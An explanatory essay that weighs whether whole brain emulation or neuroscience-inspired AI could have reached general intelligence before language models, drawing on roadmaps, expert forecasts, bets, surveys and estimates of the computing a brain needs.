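# Could neuroscience-inspired AI or whole brain emulation have reached general intelligence before language models?

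## The question, the rival routes and how to test the explanations

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular brain into software so closely that the software behaves as the brain would. Neuroscience-inspired AI is built on a theory of how brains compute, without copying any particular brain. Both ideas had advocates well before language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, became the first broadly capable AI in the 2020s. The question is whether either approach could have reached general intelligence first. General intelligence means the ability to do most human cognitive work, including unfamiliar work, at about a skilled person's level. People who ask why the brain-derived routes fell behind usually blame a shortage of money, computing hardware or scientific understanding, and we can test each explanation's predictions against the historical record.

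### Neurons, synapses and the cortex

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and fires when enough of them arrive close together. When it fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a thin fibre to other neurons. At most synapses, the junctions where neurons meet, the spike releases a chemical that pushes the receiving cell towards firing or away from it. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with use. Some changes fade within moments, but the lasting ones, called plasticity, are how a brain learns. Without plasticity, a copy of a brain could at best reproduce one that never learned anything new.

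The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly 140,000, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, 2025). In mammals, much of perception, planning and (in humans) language depends on the cortex, the brain's layered outer sheet. Its circuitry looks broadly similar across regions, and some theorists suspect that it repeats a single small computing module, the cortical column. If they are right, an engineer could reproduce much of what the cortex does by understanding one column and building many.

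The simplest useful mathematical neuron is the point neuron, which treats the whole cell as one unit. In the leaky integrate-and-fire version, the cell's voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

Here the incoming current I, scaled by the cell's resistance R, raises the voltage V, and the leak pulls it back towards its resting value at a rate set by τ. When V crosses a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and track the ion channels in each. Nobody knows how much of this detail a working copy of a brain would need.

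### Copying a brain

The standard plan for emulation comes from a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the discussions there into a roadmap with three stages: scanning, interpretation and simulation. Scanning means preserving a brain chemically, cutting it into thin slices and imaging them. The workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest fibres are only about 50 nanometres across. Software then interprets the images by correcting distortions, tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses, sorting the cells into types and estimating how strongly each part acts on the next. This produces a database of parts and connections. The simulation uses the database to compute the brain's activity over time, and includes at least a rough body and environment for the brain to control.

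The plan is attractive because it seems to require little theory. A programmer can copy a program byte for byte without knowing what it is for, and Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that a brain could similarly be emulated from a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which they affect one another. They still thought some understanding was necessary, because somebody has to know which details to scan. The plan also assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, a summary can replace the finer workings without affecting the result. Most of the workshop's participants put the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the cell's chemistry. If no such level exists, whole brain emulation will fail however much money or computing power is available.

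"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". Suppose a brain's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its output is g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. In Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, the model simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F and f are the same rule once the states are relabelled. This strict standard is too demanding for a chaotic system, which the brain very plausibly is, because even the smallest error grows until the model's states diverge from the brain's. They therefore suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors need only stay below the brain's own noise.

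*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. So a chatbot with someone's personality is no evidence of progress in emulation. The report requires even a minimal emulation to have nearly all the neurons, modelled at least as point neurons, a variety of cell types, an accurate map of the synapses (a connectome), and a time step fine enough for spikes. A model that meets these conditions is a candidate, and its accuracy is measured separately.

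Their three core capabilities differ a little from the 2008 stages. Recording the activity of living neurons is now a separate task alongside mapping and modelling, because nobody can yet reliably predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. This is a problem for the original plan. A wiring map doesn't determine many of the model's parameters, so experimenters have to set them by watching neurons fire or by switching some neurons on and off.

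### Building on a theory, or training on text

Neuroscience-inspired AI, unlike whole brain emulation, does not require scanning a brain. Some researchers start from the cortical column, and others from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and learns from the errors, or from active inference, which extends the idea to actions that reduce expected surprise or uncertainty. A small team can write a program and test it within weeks, but the theory behind it has to be right about something that matters for intelligence and specific enough to put into code.

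Work on whole brain emulation could also contribute to neuroscience-inspired AI. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that partial success in emulation might help AI if researchers could extract the circuits and learning rules of the cortex and run them efficiently as a general learning system. Such a system would not be a copy of any particular person, and it could be built long before anyone had scanned a whole human brain.

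Engineers can build a language model without a scan or a theory of the brain. They show a network a passage of text and have it predict what comes next. Backpropagation then calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts all the connections slightly. After a very large number of repetitions, they usually train the network further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. The network's units are based on a much simplified model of the neuron, but the overall design does not follow any theory of how brains compute.

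Language models succeeded without an explanation of why the method works. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist quoted by Johnson in a University of California article, says "we do not understand why we were successful." Their builders could still make progress by measuring the prediction error, changing something and trying again. This makes it harder to argue that a general lack of understanding held back the other routes. The useful question for each brain-derived route is which specific knowledge it could not do without.

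### The clock

Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it to build its first GPT model in 2018 and in 2020 released GPT-3, which could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the general public in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In September 2024 it released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering.

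The pace then picked up. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's.

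People disagree about whether any of this amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believed the company had reached it (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Seven months earlier, Chen, Belkin and colleagues had argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) that language models already qualified. They set out three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert performance across several fields, and revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. In their view, the leading models had met the first two, and asking for the third confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

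ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, defines AGI differently. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, AGI is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test consists of games without instructions, and every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched, according to R&D World. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, it also needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed goals. No generally accepted test could settle the matter, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The definition given at the outset requires AI to do *most* human cognitive work, and in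 late 2026 AI looks very close to meeting it. The 41.3% result on freelance projects is one reason for a strict judge to wait a little longer before calling it AGI.

Changing the threshold for general intelligence changes the question, though not equally for both rivals. If passing for human in conversation is enough, language models had met the threshold by March 2025, when researchers at UC San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. By ARC Prize's standard, no system has formally reached general intelligence. A brain-derived system could still be first, probably with a good deal of help from language models, so under that standard the question is more about the future than the past.

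The choice hardly matters for emulation. According to the Allen Institute, scientists now expect a human emulation in perhaps a few decades, so a year or two either way makes no difference. An easier test wouldn't help much either, because a faithful mouse emulation, though a major scientific achievement, would not meet any definition of general intelligence, and a faithful human emulation would meet nearly all of them. The date matters more for neuroscience-inspired AI, because a working idea about the cortex could in principle go from paper to product in the time between ChatGPT and Astra.

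### Which changes to the past count

A live historical possibility is an outcome that would probably have followed from a modest, plausible change in past choices, without knowledge or tools that nobody could have had at the time. For example, a funder might have doubled a programme's budget, or a laboratory might have chosen to study another animal. Giving the researchers of 1990 a modern chip factory and a complete map of the mouse brain is too large a change, because almost anything could have come first if history can change without limit.

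The date of the change makes a large difference. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm in 1986, and Sandberg and Bostrom place the peak of interest in dedicated neural-network chips in the early 1990s. If a change in 1990 had sustained that interest, its effects would have had 27 years to compound before the transformer appeared in 2017, which is plenty of time for new instruments and discoveries. But a path that needs five further advances, each with a 70% chance of arriving in time given the ones before it, has only about a 17% chance of success. Better chips for neural networks would also have helped the predecessors of language models, perhaps more than they helped brain models.

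A change made in 2015 is far easier to assess than one made in 1990. Fast graphics processors and deep learning already existed, Europe's Human Brain Project was two years into a programme of roughly €1 billion, and the limits of what researchers could measure are documented. But the transformer was only two years away and Astra eleven, so the change would have had to work quickly, mostly through existing tools. The 2015 case therefore tests whether more money or better organisation could have turned existing methods into general intelligence within about a decade. The 1990 case tests whether the methods themselves could have come sooner, which is harder to know and would remain an open question even if the answer for 2015 were no.

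### What each explanation predicts

If lack of money was the obstacle, well-funded projects should have outperformed poorly funded ones working at the same time with the same tools. The small size of the field gives this explanation some support. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 even with neighbouring fields included. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that money could readily buy more microscopes and computers but would speed up neuroscientific understanding much less. A well-funded project's failure is therefore evidence against the money explanation only if the project spent its money on what was missing.

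If a hardware shortage was the obstacle, we would also expect the same system to improve when its builders give it more computing, and models of small brains to work before models of large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom predicted this sequence, with emulations of more and more complex animals appearing as computers improved. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can now run a model of an entire insect nervous system. They regard memory and the links between chips as tighter limits than raw speed for mammals, so more computing has to include those too. If a model fly behaves wrongly, then, a lack of processors is unlikely to be the reason. Neuroscience-inspired AI can be tested more simply, by running the program at ten or a hundred times the scale and seeing whether it improves.

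If a lack of understanding held the field back, extra money and computing power should have achieved little until researchers found particular facts about the brain, and progress should then have been quick. Supporters of this explanation need to name a missing fact and show that models improved once researchers had it. Otherwise the explanation can't be refuted, since anyone can say of a failed project that its builders didn't understand the brain well enough. Candidates include the direct electrical junctions between some neurons, the supporting cells called glia, and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once. Zanichelli and colleagues list all three and regard it as unsettled which of them a faithful copy needs.

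Missing data fits none of the three explanations neatly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the quantity and quality of experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Researchers with more money could collect some of that data with existing instruments, so its absence counts towards the money explanation. But no instrument can yet record other data, such as the activity of every neuron in a living mouse brain. A bigger budget in 2015 would not have produced that data, though a budget in 1990 for inventing better instruments might have brought it closer.

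The shortages also worsen one another. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that slow progress in one part of the field reduces demand for results from the others and so reduces their funding, which means a lack of understanding can look like a lack of money. They expected funding that arrived late, after the basic problems were solved, to go into scaling up small demonstrations. The same sum spent earlier might have achieved far less. The rival routes were also linked. Much of the recent fall in the cost of mapping brains comes from AI software that traces neurons through microscope images, and that software grew out of the same deep learning that produced language models. In an imagined history, slowing language models to give the brain-derived routes more time might therefore have slowed brain mapping as well.

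## What experts forecast before and after language models

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that 20 of 32 people surveyed at a machine intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011 expected the first human-level machine to be either a copy of a brain or substantially inspired by one. Eight of the 20 expected a copy. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and are scored for accuracy. In October 2025, the 434 forecasters on its question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1% chance of coming first.

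Hindsight explains some of that fall, because by 2025 everybody could see which approach was ahead. The older forecasts are better evidence of what seemed possible at the time, since the forecasters didn't yet know the result. But an approach can seem feasible simply because nobody has reached its hardest step, and no forecaster in either period had seen a faithful emulation of even a worm.

### Promises with dates

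Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expected engineers to find much of the software for intelligent machines by reverse-engineering the brain. According to the cover of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), machines would have the brain's memory and computing capacity by 2020, and human attributes soon afterwards. Kurzweil also expected that by around 2030 computers would have read all the world's literature, and people would believe machines that claimed to be conscious. In late 2026 his timing looks rather good, and reading the world's literature is a fair description of how a language model learns. He was much less accurate about the method, since nobody scanned a brain to build those models.

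Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, shortened his timetable for simulating the brain within three years. In 2006, a year after starting the Blue Brain Project to model brain tissue in detail, he told an audience that the project "is probably going to outlive all of us", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. By 2015 he had also founded the Human Brain Project with European money, and Blue Brain had modelled about 30,000 rat neurons, or 0.15% of the animal's brain. Ten years after his TEDGlobal talk there was still no simulated human brain, as The Atlantic reported in *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019).

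Markram blamed political resistance for slowing the work. He also said he had never set out to make an artificial intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast of a talking hologram. Many neuroscientists had thought the plan implausible from the start, so the 2009 date reflects his own view more than expert opinion.

Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, argued in the book *On Intelligence* (2004) that a new understanding of the brain would lead to truly intelligent machines. He then co-founded Numenta to reverse-engineer the cortex. In 2014 he told a conference in California that "we're going to finish this off in less than five years", a remark quoted in The Gospel Herald's *Palm Computing and Numenta Founder Jeff Hawkins Says True Machine Intelligence Now*. He also called Numenta's path the quickest one to intelligent machines. Numenta's first commercial product from this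 research looked for unusual patterns in computer servers' behaviour. By 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, Numenta had no machine that could think and reason on its own.

Others shared Hawkins's view that the cortex was a promising model for AI. Dileep George, another Numenta co-founder, left in 2010 to start Vicarious, which raised money from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Terrence Sejnowski, a prominent computational neuroscientist, predicted that computers would soon mimic the brain's workings. Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent not* replied that the examples he cited, Blue Brain and an IBM simulation with as many neurons as a cat's brain, showed how implausible this was.

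Torsten Wiesel, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on vision, said in 1998 that scientists would need "at least a century, maybe even a millennium" to understand the brain, according to Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*. Eminent neuroscientists' estimates therefore differed by a factor of ten or more. When specialists disagree this much, an outsider can find an expert to support almost any date, so a famous scientist's promise of a brain by 2019 is very weak evidence about whether anyone could have built one.

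### Hanson's bets on emulation

The economist Robin Hanson had a more careful argument for putting emulation first. He thought that neurons could be copied without being understood, but he mainly argued that complex systems that have adapted to their surroundings over a long time, such as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, contain a great deal of detail that would be very expensive to recreate. The human mind is one of the most intricately adapted systems we know, and the world economy has in turn adapted to human minds. Hanson therefore expected new minds that inherited this detail wholesale to have a strong advantage over minds that engineers designed from scratch.

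Language models suggest that Hanson's premise was better than his conclusion. Their builders drew an enormous amount of adapted human detail from existing text instead of writing out everything a mind needs to know. That text was much easier to collect than the wiring of a brain. Hanson was comparing emulation with designing a mind from scratch, and training on text avoids much of the work of both.

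Hanson bet on his view at even odds against Joshua Fox. The stake was the final value of $3,000 invested in funds that track the American stock market. They would settle the bet when artificial intelligences of human level or better first routinely controlled more computing power than ordinary biological humans did, counting human brains as computing power. Hanson would win if emulations controlled most of the AIs' computing power, and Fox would win if other kinds of AI did.

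They also agreed to judge a borderline system by whether it was closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to general algorithms of the kind found in AI journals. Hanson would probably have lost the bet if the system had been a program based loosely on the cortex.

These terms are about dominance, which may come long after the first human-level machine. The human side includes about eight billion brains, so the bet is probably still open. Hanson later took the same side in a bet with the forecaster Matthew Barnett on whether emulations would come before de novo AGI, meaning general AI not copied from a brain. Barnett asked Metaculus users about the outcome in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024, 71 of them collectively gave Hanson a 3% chance.

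### What the conference polls asked

Polls cover more people's views than promises and bets do, but the early ones were small and their wording matters a lot. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College attended by many prominent AI researchers. The organisers asked when we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 89 people, 44 said within 50 years, including five who thought we already understood enough. The rest said a century or more, or never.

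On another question, only 23 of 123 respondents expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years. If we take both answers at face value, many respondents thought neuroscientists would gain the necessary understanding well before engineers built the machine. But they were answering a dozen multiple-choice questions that day and may not have compared their answers.

The Oxford poll of 2011 is the only early one that asked directly which kind of machine would come first. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents had to circle the most likely of three descriptions of the first such machine:

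- extremely close to biology, meaning whole brain emulation (8 votes)
- substantially inspired by biology (12 votes)
- completely artificial, related to the brain as planes are to birds (12 votes)

Statistically, this is no different from an even split. The middle description, "substantially inspired", is also broad enough that someone who chose it in 2011 could now claim to have been right, because language models run on networks of loosely neuron-like units.

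Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name a milestone that would mean human-level machine intelligence was less than five years away. Eight of the 24 answers mentioned brain emulation, usually of an animal such as a mouse, a dog or a monkey. Others mentioned the Turing test, an AI that could do AI research at a human level, and winning an Oxford Union-style debate. Nobody mentioned a program that predicts text. Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised readers to treat it with great caution.

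Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012–13 was larger. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses:

- 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 72 from two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence
- 26 from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- 29 from the 100 most cited living authors in AI

They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked which research approaches might contribute the most to developing it, and let people choose as many as they liked from a list. These were the most popular answers:

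| Research approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Findings from cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms taken from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with bodies | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Emulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |
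| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |

Neuroscience came slightly ahead of artificial neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, the three items that together come closest to describing a language model. But the differences are small, and respondents were asked what would contribute, so someone could tick "computational neuroscience" while expecting it to provide one useful idea for a machine built mostly by other means. The 42% who chose neuroscience took it seriously as a source of ideas, but they did not necessarily expect a machine based on a theory of the cortex to arrive first.

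Support for emulation was much more concentrated. Among people from the artificial general intelligence conferences, 46% chose it, and they accounted for about two thirds of all its votes. None of the 29 most cited AI authors who replied chose it, although a sample that small is still compatible with support of up to about 10% in that group. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the Oxford conferences themselves, at an institute where emulation was a regular topic. So emulation looked like a serious contender in 2012 mainly within a particular community.

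### Sandberg's model of when emulation would arrive

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to replace a single guess about the date with many guesses about its causes. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result and repeats the process many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures. In each of them, emulation arrived once the last of three requirements was in place:

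T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For example, in a run where scanning was ready in 2038, adequate hardware in 2045 and neuroscience in 2060, emulation arrived in 2060 because neuroscience was the last obstacle.

To estimate when hardware would be ready, the model first picked at random the level of biological detail an emulation would need, which determined the amount of computing required, C. Sandberg centred the possible levels on detailed models of the neuron's electrical behaviour, in line with the 2007 Oxford workshop. The model then picked a budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and a curve, M(t), for the computing power a dollar would buy in year t, fitted to random resamples of historical data. Hardware was ready when M(t) × B reached C.

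Sandberg used simpler rules for scanning and neuroscience. He assumed that serious work on scanning would start at a random point in the next 30 years and typically take ten years, give or take ten. Neuroscience had the same starting date, but the time it would take varied much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. He thought neuroscience was the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can tell which past projects the problem resembles until they have learned a good deal about it.

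His main version gave a median arrival date of 2064, with half of the dates falling between 2053 and 2080, and a 2.4% chance of arrival before 2040. All these figures assume that emulation arrives eventually. The paper also gave results for an older set of computing data compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and for a curve on which computing power grows exponentially without limit.

| Computing data and curve | Median date | Last obstacle in successful runs | Runs that never had enough computing |
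|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, levelling off | 2064 | hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | 20% |
| Nordhaus's data, levelling off | 2059 | neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% | 51% |
| Exponential growth | 2115 | usually hardware | none |

If we count the runs that failed for lack of computing power along with those in which hardware arrived last, hardware was the main obstacle in about two thirds of runs on either set of data. Much of the apparent difference between the first two rows over whether hardware or neuroscience is the bigger problem comes from leaving out the failed runs.

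That conclusion depends on the assumption that the price of computing soon stops falling. In *Computing cost floor soon*, a response to the first version of the model, Hanson called it wildly implausible that computing would hit a permanent floor by about 2040 while still costing far more than a biological brain. He also pointed out that a fixed range of budgets leaves out economic growth. However, removing the floor made the median date for emulation 51 years later, because the exponential curve followed the slower long-run trend in computing. The date was evidently very sensitive to which period of computing history Sandberg used.

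We also can't learn much from the model about whether more money would have helped, because its budget pays only for computers. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a budget a thousand times larger brings the hardware date forward by about 20 years. That could matter a good deal, but more money doesn't change the model's scanning or neuroscience dates, because Sandberg drew both without reference to funding. He described the results as largely a combination of his own guesses and wanted readers to treat them with great caution.

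Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 as their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, 24 years before Sandberg's median for emulation. Although the distributions overlap a great deal and the milestones differ, anyone who accepted both medians in 2014 expected another kind of AI to come first. In a 2009 talk, Sandberg said that the emulation timetable "puts a time limit on ai", meaning that emulation would come first if ordinary AI took too long. So early forecasters who favoured emulation could have expected ordinary AI to advance slowly, without expecting neuroscience to advance quickly.

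### After language models

Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* opened for forecasts in November 2016. By the time users put the chance of emulation coming first at 1%, ordinary AI no longer looked slow. The question resolves as yes if somebody creates a functioning, lasting and sane emulated human before any other digital system equals or surpasses most or all core human cognitive abilities. If neither has happened by 2060, it resolves as ambiguous. A theory-based model of the cortex would count against emulation, so the 1% doesn't measure the chances of neuroscience-inspired AI.

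Metaculus users estimated November 2073 in response to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full* (2019). Anyone who accepts that date and expects human-level AI within a decade or two will think emulation is very unlikely to come first. Discussion has moved on accordingly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent memo, considers the timing of emulation relative to superintelligence and whether emulations could still help make the transition safer.

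Neuroscientists are more cautious about the human brain than Metaculus users are. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, in *What are memories made of*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. The group consisted of 33 specialists in how brains store memories and 279 people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. They were asked for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

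| Species | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Under the survey's strict standard for emulation, nobody could tell the copy's behaviour from the original's. The date for humans is also only approximate, because the list of possible answers jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the others responded, but the invitation did not mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. Two of the three authors work for organisations that preserve brains or bodies, which gives them an interest in the subject. Any influence this had on the answers would probably have made them more optimistic, yet the neuroscientists' median forecast for emulating the worm was 2045, 59 years after biologists published its wiring diagram.

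The respondents also doubted whether the data would be sufficient. Their median probability that an emulation could, even in theory, reproduce an animal's long-term memories was 40% if researchers had only the preserved brain and general knowledge of how the species' neurons behave. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells while it was alive.

Maximilian Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, is more hopeful about those recordings. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), he thinks researchers may soon be able to make robust recordings of a small insect's whole brain if present trends continue. For mice, he thinks this may take until late this century, if it happens at all. The neuroscientists' median date for a mouse emulation is earlier, 2065, so meeting it would probably require emulating a mouse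 brain without first recording most of its neurons.

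## Calculations of whether computers could have run a brain

In Sandberg's 2014 model, a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle to emulation in about two thirds of the possible futures. That result depends on how much computing a brain needs. Estimates are usually given in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) and range from about 10^12 to 10^43. Even serious estimates differ by a factor of a million or more, mostly because they are estimates of the computing needed for different things.

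### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap sets out eleven levels of detail, from abstract mental modules down to quantum physics. For most of them, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to run a human brain in real time with one multiplication:

FLOP/s = number of parts × operations per part at each step × steps per second

A model that tracks voltages and ion channels, for example, divides the brain's neurons into about 10^15 compartments. Each compartment needs about 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10^22 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom then extended two trends in computing to estimate when each level would become affordable.

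| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date on the ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and ion channels inside neurons | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also the cell's small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044 | 2087 |
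| Also its proteins | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2052 | 2100 |
| Also where those complexes are | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2063 | 2119 |
| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111 | 2201 |

Most of the 2007 workshop's participants favoured levels of detail ranging from individual spikes to small molecules. The most detailed of these levels requires ten million times as much computing as the least detailed, but supercomputers were improving so fast that the trend put the two only 25 years apart.

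The roadmap labels both sets of dates as the year when $1 million would buy enough computing. But the supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 and cost about $100 million, so they are forecasts for the world's leading machines. The first forecast has held up well. It put 10^18 FLOP/s in 2019, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, reached that speed in 2022.

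The roadmap also adjusts its dates for smaller brains. A mouse has about 0.1% of a human's synapses, so the supercomputer trend would reach the computing power needed 11 years earlier. By that estimate, the leading computer of 2008 could already have run a spiking model of a mouse brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought somewhat more detailed simulations of honeybees and sea slugs were immediately feasible. They still named computing power and money for scanning facilities as the most likely constraints on large simulations.

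### Matching the brain's abilities

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computing power needed to perform the brain's tasks, such as solving a hard software problem or reviewing a scientific paper. A system could use any internal method, since matching the brain's abilities doesn't require working the way a brain does. Carlsmith wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

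Carlsmith's preferred method counts the spikes that arrive at synapses. A human brain has perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for each arrival, with the higher figure meant to cover learning and computation in a neuron's branches. This gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

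Another method starts from a part of the brain that scientists understand fairly well, such as the retina, and scales it up. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina as a device for detecting edges and motion, which suggests 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes suggest 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gave these estimates less weight because they differ by a factor of up to a hundred million, depending on what we think the retina does and how we scale it up.

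The brain's energy use puts a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can stand in for each step, a computer shouldn't need more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s to match it. Carlsmith found this argument persuasive but not conclusive, since a computation can in principle avoid erasing anything. The roadmap's figure for small molecules is more than a thousand times higher than this limit. The two are compatible because simulating the chemistry of a process can take far more computation than the process itself usefully performs.

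### Why the figures for spiking models differ

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale emulation would need about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). A mouse would need 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. The human figure is ten times the 10^18 given in the roadmap for spiking neurons, but Carlsmith noticed that the roadmap's own inputs (10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps) multiply to 10^19. On the roadmap's trends, correcting this error makes the date for a spiking model about four to six years later.

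That still leaves a 10,000-fold gap between 10^19 and Carlsmith's 10^15. Much of it comes from how often the computer updates each synapse. A conventional simulation updates every synapse at every step, even when no spike has arrived. Carlsmith counts only the spikes that arrive, at most about one a second on average, which is 1,000 times fewer updates than in a simulation with 1,000 steps a second. The rest of the gap comes from the assumed number of synapses, which nobody has measured well for the whole human brain, and the number of operations assumed for each.

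More detailed neuron models require still more computation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, while one with explicit ion channels can take well over 1,000. Their estimates cover simple point neurons and neurons with five compartments, but a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per cell. The estimates also leave out glia, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and long-term plasticity. Without that plasticity, an emulation running at 10^19 FLOP/s could not form new memories, so that much computation would not be enough for general intelligence.

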